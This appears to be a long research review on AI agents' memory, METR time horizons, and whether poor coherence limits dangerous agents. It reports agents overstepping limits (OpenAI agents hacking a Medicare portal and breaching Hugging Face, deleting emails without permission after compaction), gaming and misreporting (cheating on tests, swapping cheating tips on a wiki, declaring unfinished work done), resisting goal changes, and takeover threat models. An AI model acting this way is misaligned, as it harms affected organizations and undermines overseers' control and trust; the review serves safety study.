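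Agents can also learn when to read their memory. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Controlled Process*, add a small controller that learns from whether each task succeeded, while the language model stays unchanged. For each kind of situation, such as an agent that has just repeated an action, the controller keeps a running estimate of how well each option has worked. The options are to search a little or a lot, search again with a different query, supply a plan from an earlier success, tidy the memory store or do nothing. With GPT-4.1 mini, the controller raised average success on six benchmarks by 2.6 to 4.2 percentage points over the memory system it controlled, and the agents read 11% to 24% fewer tokens. *AtomMem* (2026) instead trains the language model to decide when to create, read, update or delete a memory.

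Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their controller gets credit only for the current task, so it isn't rewarded when tidying the memory store helps with later tasks. On the question-answering tests, the controller also had no changing information about the agent's progress, so those results can't show that it learned when to read from memory within a task.

### Does practice make an agent faster?

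SF improved for 150 hours after his method was complete, because he was getting faster at using it. The trained agents show little of this speedup. In Yan and colleagues' tests with the Llama model, training cut the typical time for an answer from 0.65 to 0.34 seconds, probably just because the answering model learned to write less. Managing and searching the memory took about as long as before. Their other training method made answers slower.

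Feng and colleagues' system comes closer, since it does less work per question as its experience grows. But the researchers fixed that schedule in advance, whereas SF's pauses shrank without anyone planning it. Speed is also a less interesting measure for agents than for people, because SF could recall his digits faster only by practising, while Khan and Lipizzi made lookups thousands of times faster by moving the store and the embedding model.

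### Does the skill transfer?

Human memory skills transfer narrowly. SF's skill at memorizing digits did not help him remember consonants, and JC's skill at memorizing dinner orders worked for animals and metals only when the lists were structured like dinner orders. Trained agents seem to have less trouble with longer material of the same kind. *Mem-α* trained agents on texts of at most 30,000 tokens, and the agents still worked on texts of more than 400,000.

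The results are more mixed when the material changes. Yan and colleagues tested the models they had trained on LoCoMo on LongMemEval, without further training. With Llama, judged accuracy was 44% before training and 55% after. With Qwen, it rose from 53% to 58% with one training method and fell to 47% with the other. A-Mem, an untrained system that links related notes, scored 54% with Llama and 55% with Qwen, so the best trained versions were only one to three points ahead of it.

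Jia and colleagues also tested how well their method transferred from one benchmark to another, and found that the scheme for storing memories remained specific to the kind of material. As with JC's codes, part of the skill seems to have been a habit of sorting items into particular categories.

Such habits can persist after they stop being useful. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), agents that had learned to keep several memory files kept trying to write several after the researchers limited them to one. Agents trained with one file put everything into it. Different tasks also produce different habits. *MemHarness* (2026) trained agents to accept, adapt or reject the memories they retrieved. The agents came to reject about 9% of memories in simulated household tasks and 56% when shopping on a simulated website.

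Of these studies, only *EvoDisco* (2026) moved a memory policy between quite different kinds of action. It trained a policy on the household tasks and reused it for shopping, operating-system and database tasks, where it came within 2.0 to 4.4 percentage points of policies trained for each. An untrained policy might have done as well, but the study didn't try one, so whether practice on one kind of job helps an agent's memory on another remains untested.

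### Knowing what will be needed

Unlike SF and JC, the managers that store memories for agents aren't told in advance what they will have to retrieve. In Jia and colleagues' LoCoMo data, the system never used 74.6% of the stored entries to answer a question or update another memory. Storing too much takes few computing resources, but the extra items can hinder an agent, as they did with the trip-planning agents.

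Several of the trained systems don't need to predict which details will matter later. Deng and colleagues split conversations into simple facts that can answer many questions, and connect them only when a question arrives. Agents that read a very long text once and rewrite their memory as they go can erase a detail before they learn that it matters. *Look Back to Reason Forward* lets such an agent go back to any earlier version of its memory. Both methods need something to start the search, such as a question, and nobody asks the migrating agent about billing.

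*Learning Situation-Conditioned Thinking Policies for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Su, 2026) comes closest to training foresight. A language model searches an agent's past for patterns spread over long periods, such as a heavy load on a machine, a slight vibration much later, and then a positioning error. A small model learns from these patterns what the agent should think about. After the load and the vibration, it prompts the agent to consider a positioning error before one happens. With enough repeated examples, the small model gave the right prompt every time. With 30,000 past situations, it took about a tenth as long as searching through them.

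The perfect scores suggest that the patterns were easy. The method also learns from repetition, but the engineer gives the billing rule only once, and the agent may never have broken such a rule before. A model could perhaps learn the general habit from thousands of other jobs, so that when it reads "never alter these records", it associates the rule with scripts that run on the whole database. Ericsson and Kintsch's experts acquire a similar habit from years in one field.

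No experiment seems to test whether an agent recalls an instruction when its current step doesn't bring it to mind. A researcher would have to give an agent an instruction once, let it work until the instruction had left its context window, then set it a step that the instruction covers but doesn't bring to mind, and score it on what it does to the billing tables. Memory-R1 and the systems that learn what to store, which cue to use and how to rank memories were all tested mainly on questions about past conversations, where the agent can tell from the question that there is something to remember.

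## How long a task agents can finish, and what stops them

An agent could answer every question about a past conversation and still not finish a two-day server migration. The usual measure of how long a task an agent can finish is its time horizon, introduced in 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, used 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people a few seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another took about an hour, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster took eight hours. METR measures an agent's horizon in three steps:

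1. Skilled people attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length.
2. The agent attempts each task, now six times, and software scores the results.
3. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate and finds the task length at which it crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. It is an S-shaped logistic curve against the logarithm of t. When t equals h, the agent's chance is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a k of about 0.86. An agent with a ten-hour horizon would then have an 80% chance on a two-hour task and a 20% chance on a fifty-hour task.

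The time a person needs for a task measures its difficulty, not how long the agent ran. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Human time also doesn't show how much the agent had to remember. One eight-hour task might depend on dozens of earlier results, and another on a single difficult idea.

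METR tries to exclude work that is long only because there is a lot of it. It would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split them up. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals new problems that only someone who knows the earlier attempts can understand.

The people whose work METR times are also new to each job. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors make some repairs to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The maintainers already knew the code and its past bugs, and in Ericsson and Kintsch's theory, such knowledge lets experts use long-term memory. A time horizon therefore compares an agent with skilled people who lack much of the memory that makes an expert fast.

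### The latest figures

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons are now doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year. The best public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks whose answers software can check. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. METR needed the new tasks because its older set could not give reliable measurements above 16 hours.

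Agents do less well on tasks where success is a matter of judgment or takes a long time to become clear, though they are improving at these too. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests clearly useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where software can score an attempt immediately.

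*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of open-ended research in which agents had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time to try to invent a new way of training models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human-developed technique that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of that technique's improvement.

Reanalyses of METR's data suggest that the growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if all the human times were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, so a horizon of 27 hours would become 12 or 62 hours.

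METR also bases its task times only on successful attempts. This makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who would have taken longest often fail or give up. Counting the failures raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If stronger people attempted the harder tasks, METR would also have underestimated how long those tasks are, which might affect the growth rate as well. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias.

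The choice of tasks matters more. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for the AIs. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

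Forecasts are even more uncertain. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four models to METR's earlier data. All four fit equally well but gave very different forecasts.

### Shorter horizons inside the companies

OpenAI reports a much lower figure for its own work. Its agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which takes the figure from OpenAI's November report on how much coding agents speed up its research, *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI had said in a September report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), that its agents could carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both can be true, since an agent may finish some tasks that take days and still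 fail at about half of those that take two to four hours.

The gap between 27 hours and two to four hours may be partly due to whose working time is counted. If people who know a project work 5 to 18 times faster than METR's contractors, they would need 1.5 to 5.4 hours for work that takes the contractors 27. OpenAI's tasks fall within that range, assuming its estimates are for researchers who know the work.

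This can't explain the gap at 80% success. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that the best 80% horizon on METR's scale was 26.7 hours at the start of September. Internally, agents reached 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, so the METR-scale horizon was 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. When Naam compared the same models inside and outside the companies, the ratios were still 33 and 41. METR did not measure the 26.7 hours. Naam estimated it by converting scores on ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks, into time horizons.

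Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear instructions. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes during the task, and found that agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones that took people just as long.

Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks staff delegate may be impossible. Kwa and colleagues made sure that a person could complete every task in their set, but a researcher may ask an agent for something nobody could do, or leave out a detail the agent needs. If 15% of tasks are impossible, an agent has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. An internal 80% horizon therefore depends on how well people delegate as well as on how long a task the agent can finish.

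### A constant rate of failure

If length itself is what stops agents, their success should fall with length in a predictable way. In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes counted in human working time. Its success would then have a half-life, as a radioactive substance does:

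P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the earlier calculation from accuracy per step, with minutes in place of steps. Ord found that it fit METR's 2025 data fairly well. His explanation was that a long task may consist of many smaller ones, and that failing any of them ends the attempt.

For an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, METR's curve and Ord's give these task lengths:

| Chance of success | METR's curve, with k = 0.86 | Constant failure rate |
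|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 90% | 47 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 80% | 2 hours | 3 hours 13 minutes |
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 20% | 50 hours | 23 hours |

If Ord is right, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues found that it was a fifth. This difference is only weak evidence against him, because METR (2026) warns that its 80% figures are not fully independent of its 50% figures. The curve METR uses has only two parameters, so it can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately.

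Repeated attempts at the same task are better evidence. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, six attempts at a task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time. Its success therefore depended much more on the task than on chance.

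A constant failure rate could still hold within each kind of task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 2 hours on half of its tasks and 50 hours on the other half. Its overall success rate is 50% on 6.9-hour tasks and 80% on 1.4-hour tasks, which gives the fivefold ratio that Kwa and colleagues found. Nearly all its successes on longer tasks are of the kind it is good at, so its average failure rate per hour falls as tasks get longer.

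The companies' figures suggest an even wider mixture. OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time on tasks of two to four hours. If their failure rate were constant, their 80% horizon would be roughly an hour. Naam's figure for that horizon is 12 minutes, though it is for September and the 46% appeared in November. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents are on long tasks.

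### A simulated vending business

METR's scores show whether an attempt succeeded but not how a failed attempt went wrong. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, makes such failures easier to see. In it, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for months. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It looks for suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and sends a helper to fill the machine.

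None of these steps is difficult, but a run can use more than 20 million tokens, and the agent sees only the latest 30,000. It can keep notes and search a database for anything older.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging about $2,200 in cash and inventory at the end of five runs, compared with $844 for one human player, but in its worst run it finished with less than it started with. Every model had runs that broke down, often after a small mistake. For example, an agent would assume an order had arrived because the delivery date had come, and send its helper to load goods that weren't there. One agent then decided its business had closed, and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

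Backlund and Petersson found no clear relation between when these agents broke down and when their 30,000 tokens filled up and old messages began to drop out. This suggests that the agents did not simply run out of memory, though an agent could still have lost one important fact much later, or failed to look in its notes. But in the case of the missing goods, the agent did not need to remember anything from weeks before. It could have checked whether the order had arrived, or waited a day.

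Later models have done much better. Andon Labs introduced a harder version in November 2025, with a simulated year of trading and suppliers who may cheat the agent. Gemini 3 Pro ended the year with an average of about $5,500, and in February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000. These averages don't show how many runs broke down.

### The same model in another harness

A new model may remember better, reason better or check its work more often, so rising scores can't show which weakness used to end the attempts. Researchers can learn more by keeping the model and changing the software around it. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *LongHorizon-Harness*, list results from WeaveBench, a set of 114 jobs that an agent does partly on screen and partly by typing commands. The same two models completed these percentages of the jobs in four harnesses:

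| Model | Claude Code | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.2% | 35.1% | 28.1% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.9% | 33.3% | 31.6% | 35.1% |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models each did best in their own company's harness (Claude Code and Codex, respectively) and worst in the other's, perhaps because the companies train their models to use their own tools. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded only a third as often in Codex as in Claude Code.

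Ma and colleagues built their own harness on the idea that an agent should not keep track of a job in the same growing record in which it does the work. Their harness divides the agent into three roles, usually played by the same model:

- The manager keeps a written account of the job and chooses the next piece of work. It has no access to the computer.
- The executor does that piece of work. It starts with an empty context window and receives the original task, the written account and its instructions, and the harness discards its record afterwards.
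- The auditor inspects the computer, without changing anything, to see what the executor has really done.

The manager's account lists the job's requirements, the files the agent has made and the facts it has found. The manager marks each entry as completed, pending, blocked or untrusted, and may mark one as completed only when the auditor's evidence supports it. The manager can go through the list and see what is missing, as JC could with his categories at a table of customers.

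Qwen 3.7-Plus completed 51.8% of WeaveBench jobs (59) with Claude Code and 80.7% (92) with the new harness, which still ran its executor inside Claude Code. Its score also rose from 69.7% to 77.2% on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and from 2.8% to 8.3% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of desktop tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 improved from 20.0% to 34.3% on part of OSWorld.

The OSWorld results show that the model matters as well as the harness. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of those tasks without the new harness, more than twice as many as Qwen did with it.

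The agents did better although the harness discarded most of what they had seen and done, so they can hardly have been failing because they lacked a complete record. A short, accurate account of the current state evidently helped them more, at least on these tasks. But the harness changes several things at once: the executor starts afresh, the account is kept separate from the work, and a second instance of the model checks the results. Using three roles may also take more computing than using one, which alone can raise scores.

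In the migration, the manager would list "never alter the billing records" as a requirement, and every new executor would see it. The auditor would check the billing tables after the date script had run. Unless the manager had recognised the danger and told the executor to leave those tables out, the auditor would catch the mistake only after the script had changed the records.

### Telling the causes apart

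Long attempts fail because agents lose information, make errors of judgment, don't check their work or can't recover from a mistake. One failed run can involve all four problems. Suppose the agent has run the date script on the billing tables and reported that the migration is finished. The final state of the servers doesn't show which problem caused the failure, but an engineer could find out by rerunning parts of the job.

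The engineer could first restart the agent from just before it wrote the script and show it the billing rule. If it now leaves the tables alone, it had lost the rule or failed to retrieve it, but if it still changes them, the problem is its judgment. The engineer would need to run the agent several times both with and without the reminder, because it may act differently each time.

Zhao and colleagues made a similar comparison by giving the model exactly the right evidence. Judging by their results, a perfect memory would have prevented less than half of its errors. The tasks that GPT-5 failed every time also point to poor judgment or missing knowledge. METR states each task's requirements at the start, so an agent that only sometimes forgot them would probably succeed on other attempts.

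The engineer could test whether checking is the problem by adding an auditor and leaving the rest of the agent unchanged. Asking the agent to review its own work is a weaker test, because Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it unless they can check it against something external, such as the state of the servers. They also list declaring a half-finished job done as a typical failure on long tasks. Owen and Bye found agents' research results disappointing, and they warn in their article's subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise".

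An auditor is little use to an agent that can't fix its mistakes. To test recovery, the engineer could copy the servers as they were just after the mistake and give a copy to each of two agents, telling both that something is wrong. One agent gets the full record of the job, and the other gets only the task and a short summary of the current state. If only the second repairs the damage, the full record is hindering the first, as happened when Sinha and colleagues filled a model's record with wrong answers. If only the first succeeds, the summary left out something important. If both fail, the damage may be permanent or the repair too difficult for the model.

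Recovery from mistakes is probably among the abilities that have improved most. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth in time horizons mainly to agents' greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. A harness can make recovery easier by saving a copy of the servers at the end of each stage. The agent could then return to the last good copy, much as Imreh could restart the Presto from the beginning of a section. But a saved copy helps only if the agent or an auditor notices the mistake and nothing outside the servers has changed in the meantime. For example, restoring a copy can't recall invoices already sent with the wrong dates.

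## Whether poor coherence limits dangerous agents

Invoices with the wrong dates are an embarrassment, but an autonomous agent could do much worse. Some researchers find reassurance in how often agents fail at long tasks. The argument has three steps:

1. The gravest harms an agent could cause on its own, such as gradually taking control of its developers' computers, would need a long plan.
2. Agents lose coherence over long runs.
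3. Poor coherence therefore limits how dangerous agents can be.

If this is right, it holds whatever an agent's goals are, because an agent can't carry out a harmful plan that it keeps losing track of. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, write that agents' inability to pursue goals steadily over long contexts currently reduces the risks from deception and manipulation, and that agents without this weakness would be a greater threat. Chen and colleagues consider unreliability on long tasks the main obstacle to using agents for lasting real-world work, and this unreliability should hinder harmful work too.

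### The hot mess theory

The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) conjectured that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently, which he called the hot mess theory of intelligence. People, who seem to be the smartest animals, have inconsistent goals and often sabotage their own plans. If very intelligent AI is similar, it won't relentlessly pursue a single goal, as people who fear an AI takeover usually assume, and its failures should look more like industrial accidents than like conquest.

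Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea on 14 acquaintances with backgrounds in neuroscience or machine learning. Some of them listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, famous people and institutions. Five people then ranked the list by intelligence, and six ranked it by coherence, meaning how well each entity's behaviour fits the pursuit of one fixed goal. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entities that ranked as more intelligent also ranked as less coherent.

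He acknowledges that this evidence is weak. The raters disagreed widely about coherence, and they may have mistaken plans they couldn't follow for a lack of plans. He also points out that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share of that capability it applies coherently. If an AI became ten times as capable while that share fell from 80% to 40%, it would be five times as effective.

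### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a group that includes Sohl-Dickstein, replaced opinions with measurements. They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one. Variance is how much the results differ from one attempt to the next. The researchers define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error. It is close to 0 if the model fails in the same way every time, as an agent with the wrong goal might, and close to 1 if its failures are all different.

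Suppose a coding agent should always pass a certain test, which counts as 1, but passes it in only a share p of its attempts. Its bias is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so

error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

and its error-incoherence is p(1 − p)/(1 − p), or simply p. An agent that passes three times in ten has an error of 0.7, made up of 0.49 from bias and 0.21 from variance, and an error-incoherence of 30%.

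Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on tasks that included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of its actions. Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty alone might have explained the rise. To check, the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate on average, but their errors were much less consistent.

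On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent than those of smaller ones, but on the hardest questions the trend was noisy and either flat or slightly reversed. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, their bias shrank faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the goal sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

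Averaging several answers to a question cut the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. An agent can rarely average its actions this way, because actions such as deleting a database can't be repeated and averaged.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably fail inconsistently rather than by pursuing a stable wrong goal. They make an exception for goals that developers specify badly in training. Errors from such goals could become the most common kind as models get better at doing what they were trained to do.

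### Objections to the measure

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it doesn't depend on how large the error is. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, an online critique, describes a hypothetical model with a variance of a thousandth and a bias of a millionth. Almost all of its error is variance, so it counts as highly incoherent, but it does almost exactly what it was trained to do. The coding example has the same problem. An agent that improves from passing the test 10% of the time to 90% also goes from 10% to 90% error-incoherence.

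Consistent errors can also come from a lack of skill or knowledge rather than a wrong goal. GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks on every attempt, probably for this reason, and this measure would put those failures in the same class as the pursuit of a wrong goal. The critique makes the same objection to the experiment with small models, whose bias came from a lack of ability. It also argues that in most of the results on model size, coherence stayed the same or improved.

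One of the researchers replied that the word "coherence" had caused confusion, and the paper now uses "error-incoherence". He said the measure covers how consistent a model's errors are across separate attempts, but not how many errors it makes or whether the errors within one attempt agree with each other. Whether errors agree within an attempt matters most for the argument about danger, because an agent that chose a different harmful goal in every run, then pursued it steadily for days, would have high error-incoherence.

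A reader's comment on the critique points out that Google is probably less coherent than it was with fewer than ten employees, but can do far more. The hot mess research is good evidence that errors become harder to predict as tasks get longer, but not that an agent can't finish a long harmful plan. Whether it can finish depends on how often it fails, not on how varied its failures are.

### Harms that don't need one long run

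Some serious harms take only a few steps. An agent with the right permissions could delete a hospital's records or publish a company's secrets with one command, and the damage would depend on its access rather than its planning. The argument that poor coherence limits dangerous agents also applies only to plans longer than the best agents' time horizons, which reach 27 hours.

A harmful project could run for months without any one agent staying coherent that long. Each new agent could continue it by reading a written account, as agents do with jobs in Ma and colleagues' harness.

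Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) show in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that some long jobs depend little on the agent's own memory. They had agents reproduce research papers, rebuild existing programs and train small language models, and varied how much text could accumulate before the harness compacted it. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scores were about the same whether compaction came at 160,000 tokens or 380,000. GPT-5.4 did no worse even in runs with 16 or more compactions.

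Salle and colleagues attribute this largely to the agent's files. The goal of each job never changed, and after a compaction the agent could reread its own work to see what was left to do. Compaction hurt an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, more. On the research papers, it scored 0.38 with the earliest compaction and about 0.60 when compaction came at 260,000 tokens or later. But even this model's scores stayed level on rebuilding programs, where almost everything the agent needs is in its files.

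### OpenAI's incidents of 2026

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal and accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The agent was doing a health research task at the time, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Looking up health statistics is an ordinary task, well within the length that agents can complete. The breach required an agent to go too far in doing its job, but not to keep a secret plan going for months.

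In July, OpenAI disclosed a longer incident, in which its agents had breached parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. SBS's *'Literally terrifying': Does this 'rogue' experiment offer a glimpse of our future?* reports that a combination of OpenAI models was involved, during an internal test. The test measured whether agents could exploit known software weaknesses, and OpenAI, quoted by Paubox, said the models were "hyperfocused" on solving it. The activity lasted for days, according to the headline of iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

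The Hugging Face breach therefore required some coherence, but no single agent had to supply all of it. Fortune (2026) reports that the agents coordinated their work by using a file-sharing service as a message board. In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a wiki and used it to exchange tips on cheating in the company's tests. An agent that reads such messages can continue a project without having seen how it began.

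These incidents count against the idea that poor coherence prevents serious breaches. They don't show that agents can follow a hidden goal of their own for months, since OpenAI says the models were trying to complete the test they had been given. The agents pursued their task steadily and ignored its limits, which looks more like the badly specified goals that Hägele and colleagues were worried about than a hot mess.

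### How agents drift from a goal

Experiments on goal drift test whether agents lose their goals over long runs. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues had language models manage a simulated investment fund, with a goal such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. Each step was one quarter of trading. The agent received news articles and investor emails that favoured a rival goal, such as profit, but contained no instruction to switch goals.

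The researchers measured drift as the fall in the share of its budget that an agent invested according to its goal, compared with a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% would give a drift score of 0.2. When the instructions simply stated the goal, scores after 30 quarters ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit. Stressing that this was the agent's only goal removed nearly all the drift.

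The agents had more trouble when they had to pursue profit for a while and then return to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to its original goal even after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few stocks it should have sold. In general, the agents were more likely to keep the wrong stocks than to buy them.

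Most of the drift disappeared when the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length, so distance from the original instruction wasn't the main cause. When they instead replaced the agents' earlier actions with nonsense, the agents drifted more as the nonsense accumulated, which suggests that they were copying the pattern of their own record. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, but the explanation fits the experiments in which Sinha and colleagues put wrong answers into a model's record.

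Menon and colleagues repeated the test with models from 2025. Only GPT-4o mini drifted by more than small fluctuations over 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then had each model take over a fund that GPT-4o mini had already steered away from its goal. Several models that had been steady on their own continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. Some of the others identified the right goal but failed to act on it fully.

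Agents' dependence on the record can also make them keep a goal after they have been told to change it. In another test, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the instructions from profit to cutting emissions after 15 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept to the old goal. Such an agent might continue a harmful project after its developers had told it to stop, or take one over from another agent's record. This kind of drift offers no protection against dangerous agents. Newer models also keep to their goals under pressure, which weakens the claim that agents lose their goals in long runs.

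### Rules that don't survive a summary

Agents may keep their goal and still lose the rules about how to pursue it. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), Wang, Zhang and colleagues asked an agent to go through an inbox and suggest emails to delete, but not to act until told to. Once the record passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it, and the user sent a message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them.

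The rule was missing from the summary in 75 of the sessions, including 28 of the 30 with deletions. The agent therefore broke the rule in 37% of the sessions where the summary omitted it and in 8% of those where the summary included it.

*Governance Decay* (Shiyang Chen, 2026) found almost the same pattern in seven models doing nine workplace tasks. The rules included never sending email outside the company and never spending more than $100 without approval. Agents never broke a rule when the summary kept it, but broke it 38% of the time when the summary dropped it. The table shows how often agents broke the rule in each experiment.

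| Experiment | Rule in the original record | After compaction | After compaction, with the rule restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inbox | 0% | 30% | 13% |
| Workplace tasks | 0% | 30% | 0% |

Restoring the rule worked less well for the inbox, perhaps because the summary could also misstate the job. In one session, the summary replaced a request for suggestions with a plan to delete promotional emails and spam. The agent would then have had a summary that conflicted with the restored rule.

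In Shiyang Chen's experiments, the quality of the summary mattered more than which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules 7% of the time when working from its own summaries, but 53% of the time when working from summaries by DeepSeek's model. Compaction raised violations of a company's own policies by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety rules, such as not revealing secrets, by only 6. Models often follow these general rules without being told.

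The rule "Never alter the billing records" is vulnerable because nothing in a model's training would indicate that these particular tables are off limits. Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions and found that compaction dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build but 37% of those about what to leave alone. If every compaction carried the same 37% risk, the billing rule would have about a one in four chance of surviving three compactions.

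Estimates of the overall loss vary widely. Salle and colleagues found that 81% of users' instructions survived in the real sessions, compared with an average of 17% in Wang and colleagues' main tests. Wang and colleagues mostly used smaller open models to write the summaries, and inserted each rule once into a long record about other things. Real users' instructions are usually about the work, so a summary is more likely to include them.

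Repeated compaction makes the problem worse, because each new summary is based on the last. Agents rebuilding programs had three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the summary left out about one rule after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, even though its prompt asked for lasting constraints. But the cheating that Salle and colleagues observed had begun before the first compaction, so lost rules can't explain why it started. An agent that is already cheating may also have little incentive to repeat the rule it is breaking in its summary.

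Software can prevent much of this loss by storing rules separately and adding them back after each compaction. Wang and colleagues kept more than 90% of the rules this way, and Shiyang Chen's version needed only about 47 tokens. This is an easy fix for the billing rule if the software recognises it as a rule.

### Keeping the task but losing its limits

An agent can therefore be coherent in pursuing a task but not in keeping to its constraints. Almost everything around it is a reminder of the task, including unfinished files, failing tests and users who tell it to continue, but hardly anything reminds it of a constraint until it is about to violate one. Summaries also tend to keep the task and leave out the constraints. Salle and colleagues suggest that this is because the model includes what it needs to continue, and it can continue without the constraints, though not correctly.

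An agent that lost both its task and its constraints would probably achieve little, as the argument from incoherence predicts. If it lost only the constraints, it would finish the server migration efficiently but also rewrite every date in the billing tables. In this second case, poor coherence makes the agent more dangerous. A benchmark that scores only the finished work wouldn't detect the lost constraints, so developers could keep improving an agent's scores without making it better at following its constraints.

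### What lasting memory changes

So far, agents' errors have mostly not carried over from one job to the next. Seth Herd (2025) argues in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that this will change once agents keep what they learn between sessions. They will accumulate new beliefs and habits, which may shift their effective alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what people want. The agent in use a year after release would then differ from the model its developer tested.

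Herd expects developers to add such memory anyway, because an agent that can't learn on the job is like an employee with severe amnesia. One reader replied that the lack of memory is probably the only thing preventing AI from replacing remote workers. A safety argument based on agents forgetting therefore depends on a weakness that companies have a strong commercial reason to fix.

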